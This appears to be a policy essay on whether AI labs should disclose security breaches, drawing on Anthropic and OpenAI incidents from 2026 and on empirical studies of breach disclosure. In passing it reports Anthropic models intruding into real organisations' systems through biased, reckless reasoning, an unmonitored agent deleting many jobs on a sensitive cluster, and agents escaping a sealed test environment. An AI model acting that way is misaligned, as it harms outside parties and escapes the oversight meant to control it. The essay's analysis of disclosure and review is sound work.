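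Anthropic learned of the incident from an outside report and then contained it within 90 minutes, according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* adds that nobody took model weights or reached customer data or the company's core networks.

This may be the incident Bloomberg reported on 21 April, when members of a Discord channel had been using Mythos for two weeks. The month, model and duration match, but Bloomberg's source described a different route, through a contractor for an evaluation company who already had permission to use Anthropic's models. If it was the same incident, the public waited almost four months for Anthropic's account of how it happened. If not, two groups used Anthropic's most restricted model without permission in the same month, and the public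 heard about one of them only in August.

The report also disclosed a lapse that involved no break-in. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons were off on the platforms where some 50,000 contractors rate its answers. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic's earlier Risk Report, published in February while the filters were still off, did not treat these platforms as a source of risk, according to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026). A company can therefore publish in good faith and still mislead its readers about problems it has not noticed. Anthropic said it now considered it more likely that there were other problems it did not know about.

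In another case, an unmonitored AI agent deleted many jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but cannot confirm this because there is no monitoring record.

The report omits some of the most useful security information. It lists ten controls that protect the model weights, but Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without saying which six. This is a sensible precaution, since the caveats could show attackers where to start, but it also means that outsiders can't fully rely on any of the ten. Anthropic promises to disclose that each redaction exists, usually with a brief reason, and to share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees. Those employees can tell whether the public version is misleading, but they aren't free to reveal what is missing.

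Anthropic also asked its own model, Claude Mythos 5, to review the chapter on misbehaving AI, and gave it access to internal documents and many of the company's Slack channels. After a 24-minute review, the model judged the chapter honest and found no claim that it thought the authors knew was false. But it objected that one passage was more reassuring than the full record allowed, and that the chapter omitted the most informative incident. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it. Readers therefore learned of an omission they could not have found themselves, although a company's own model is hardly an independent reviewer.

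In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the newsletter writer thezvi was grateful that Anthropic had shared alarming information it "did not have to disclose", assuming it had not silently left out the worst. He also noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's directors, could have asked for an external review but had not. According to his *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR later questioned the report's methodology but agreed that the risk was low.

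### What outsiders gain from disclosure

Victims benefit most when there is something they can do, so this argument does little to support announcing the theft of research.

Disclosure can also help other labs look for the same fault. OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face led Anthropic to discover three intrusions by its own models. The Office of Rep. Casar wrote in a letter to Anthropic that the company began its search two days after the announcement. The office argued that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the intrusions.

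The search also missed a set of records, which Anthropic discovered in August while gathering records for METR. The set contained a fourth intrusion, from January. Anthropic then widened the search from about 141,000 records to roughly 481 million and found nothing else as serious. If OpenAI had stayed silent, the victim of the January intrusion might never have been warned.

OpenAI's details were also useful to Anthropic. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says OpenAI's account of agents escaping a sealed test environment made clear that it should strengthen the environments themselves. Anthropic also built simulated tests from parts of the attack and ran its own models through them.

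OpenAI could have achieved some of this by writing to Anthropic privately. But it would have had to guess which organisations needed to know, and it might have missed a small evaluation company or a university running similar tests. A public account also reaches people the victim doesn't know about.

Governments also need to know how secure the labs are. As Ziosi explains, SB 53 leaves companies to manage their own risks but relies on public bodies to verify their claims. An official who reads only about a lab's controls cannot tell how often they fail. This is an argument for telling the government, though not necessarily the public. A confidential report may be more useful to officials than a public one because it can include the technical details.

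Public disclosure makes it easier to hold management to account. A regulator can shelve a damaging report, but customers, investors and job applicants can act on one that is public. Executives who expect a breach to become public have more reason to pay for defences beforehand, but also more reason to hide the breach if they think they can.

### The evidence from stolen data and share prices

*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) tested whether disclosure benefits victims. American states passed disclosure laws at different times, so the researchers could compare identity theft within each state before and after its law took effect, using reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 per cent on average.

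This modest effect may have arisen because consumers who received a notice watched their accounts more closely, or because companies improved their security to avoid having to send one. Only the second explanation could apply to stolen research, since consumers can do nothing about a leaked algorithm. The study does not separate the two well enough to show how much of the 6.1 per cent came from better security.

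*Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared attacks that listed American companies disclosed with attacks that companies withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share values fell by about 0.7 per cent in the month when a company disclosed an attack, and by about 3.6 per cent in the month when outsiders exposed one.

The authors favour the explanation that managers withhold the more severe attacks, so the larger fall partly reflects greater damage. The fall does not by itself show that investors punish concealment or that honesty benefits the company. The authors also estimate that managers disclose an attack when investors already think there is a 40 per cent chance that one has occurred.

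Even on the more hopeful reading, the figures give executives a reason to stay silent. If the same attack would cost a company 0.7 per cent of its value when the company disclosed it and 3.6 per cent when somebody else exposed it, silence would be cheaper on average whenever the chance of exposure was below about one in five. Exposure is probably less likely for stolen research than for stolen customer data, which often turns up for sale or in fraud complaints. A rival may simply use the research in its next model, where nobody would recognise it.

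These results apply directly only to listed companies, which now include Anthropic but not OpenAI. Some of a private lab's investors may hear about a breach informally, but no study measures how they react.

Mandatory disclosures can also be uninformative. The law firm Paul Hastings reviewed 75 disclosures by 48 public companies from roughly the first year of the SEC's rule on material cyber incidents. Fewer than one in ten described a material effect on the business. Companies may have filed before they knew the effects, or out of caution about incidents that turned out to be minor. In either case, investors learned that an incident had happened but little about how serious it was. If a training method were stolen from an AI lab, the lab would find the effect even harder to estimate, because it would depend on what the thief did with the method.

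### Reasons to keep a breach quiet

An announcement can guide other attackers to a flaw before the company has fixed it. Coordinated disclosure addresses this by delaying the announcement, and Anthropic and Google now plan to shorten the delay. From January 2027, Anthropic will give other companies 30 days instead of 90 to fix serious flaws that its models find in their software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. If attackers are already using a flaw, the limit is seven days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, will also move from 90 days to 30 in January 2028.

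Anthropic's reason is that the old deadlines assumed repairs happen at human speed and nobody else is likely to find the same flaw. It says "neither assumption holds today". The same reasoning applies to a flaw in a lab's own systems. If another attacker's AI could find the flaw within weeks, silence protects the lab for weeks at most and keeps other companies that use the same software from checking their own systems.

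Anthropic's deadlines cover flaws it reports to others, not breaches of its own systems, but a lab could hold itself to a similar schedule. It could announce an intrusion as soon as it had blocked the intruder's way in, then publish the technical details 30 days later, the same time Anthropic will wait after another company fixes a flaw. On that schedule, the details of Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI could have appeared in late August 2026 instead of mid-September, unless other companies with the same flaw needed more time to fix it.

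Competitors can also learn from an announcement what was worth stealing, which gave the labs a reason for silence after the Mercor breach. A lab can avoid most of this risk through partial disclosure, saying when the intrusion happened, what kind of system the intruder entered and whether the material included research, without naming the project.

However, a lab that lists only what the intruder did not take, as OpenAI did after finding the recording device, may mislead readers even if the list is accurate. A useful rule would be to state the most sensitive category that the intruder reached, or may have reached, before listing any that are safe.

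Publicity may also ruin an investigation, though this is a much weaker reason for silence once the police make an arrest or give up. But a company can keep citing an investigation long after the investigators have stopped needing its silence. This would be harder if the police had to request silence in writing and each request expired on a set date unless they renewed it.

Disclosing quickly also risks getting the facts wrong. In a 30 July 2026 post, Anthropic attributed its models' intrusions mainly to operational failures and wrote that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and that the models had been reckless. It said that it should not have made such strong claims and that its wish to disclose quickly had limited the first analysis.

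It would be a mistake to treat this as an argument for waiting until September.

 

The organisations whose systems the models had entered needed the warning in July and did not need an explanation of the models' reasoning to act on it. A lab can announce what happened, to whom and when, and say that it does not yet know why.

Security specialists are most troubled by the objection that publicity makes people inside the company less candid. Engineers will write fewer notes if they expect them to appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. Woods, Böhme, Wolff and Schwarcz found good evidence of this in *Lessons Lost* (2023), which drew on 69 expert interviews to study how companies respond to breaches. Lawyers who directed the response often advised investigators not to write down recommended repairs or produce a formal report, and restricted access to any documents that existed.

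The lawyers were mainly worried about litigation, which can follow a confidential breach as well as a public one, so keeping breaches secret from the public would not by itself restore candour. Legislators could address the cause more directly by keeping internal analyses out of court while still allowing the underlying facts as evidence. But people harmed by a breach would then find it harder to prove that the company was careless.

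Some of these objections favour telling only the government. Officials can keep a flaw secret while the lab repairs it, and they can offer help in return. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta (2026) reports that Brianna Rosen, the former White House official who has studied both companies' security, argues that labs would benefit from classified threat assessments and specialised government expertise. Agencies are more likely to give a lab a useful warning if they know what has already happened to it.

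Confidential reports do not let the public judge either the lab or the officials who are supposed to supervise it. For a theft of research, a reasonable compromise would be for the lab to report promptly and in detail to the government, then publish a short statement within a fixed period. The public would learn of the theft late and without the details, but it would not have to depend on a leak.

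### Independent review and sharing among labs

An outside reviewer can check a company's account in a way that readers cannot. The best-known example comes from outside AI. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the e-mail of senior US officials. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel of officials and private experts, concluded in 2024 that the intrusion had been preventable. It also found that Microsoft had published an inaccurate explanation of how the hackers probably got the key. Microsoft admitted the error to the board in November 2023 but did not correct the public version until March 2024, after repeated questions from the board.

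The board could not compel Microsoft to cooperate, and the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025. Reviews of AI labs have so far depended on the labs' consent as well. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to examine the Hugging Face attack but excluded its own handling of the incident from their review.

Anthropic's later agreement with METR is more generous. Anthropic says the investigation will initially run for eight weeks and that the two organizations can agree to extend it. METR can read records from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. METR could therefore ask who knew what, and when. Anthropic is not obliged to offer the same terms after its next incident.

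A standing commitment would be better than a new negotiation each time. Anthropic has suitable rules for reviewers of its Risk Reports. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, should not depend entirely on AI labs for their income, and may publish their criticisms as long as they protect confidential information. The policy requires such a review only when a report covers highly capable models and has significant redactions, or when the trust requests one. A lab could apply the same rules to reviews of any confirmed theft of weights or major research secrets, and name the reviewer in advance.

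Review is slow, however. It can establish why a lab missed a warning, but customers who need to replace a password can't wait eight weeks for the first results. It also starts only after somebody has noticed the breach and decided to call in the reviewers.

Confidential sharing among labs is much faster. A lab that finds a malicious package or a dangerous supplier can warn the others within hours, without alerting attackers or journalists. Such a warning would have been useful in April 2026, when Bloomberg withheld the name of the evaluation company through which outsiders had reached Mythos. Anthropic could have privately given the name to other labs that used the same company, but it is not known whether it did.

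Sharing information about a breach works less well when the intruder stole a secret that other labs want. A lab can safely tell its competitors which IP address the intruder used, but it will hesitate to tell them which of its methods the intruder was looking for, even though they may need that detail to judge whether the same intruder will target them. A government agency or a trusted intermediary could receive the full account and pass on only the warning, since neither is trying to build a better model.

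The labs share an interest in appearing secure, so an arrangement that only they can see may spread warnings efficiently without pressuring any of them to improve. It also leaves out non-members, including the suppliers where several of the breaches began.
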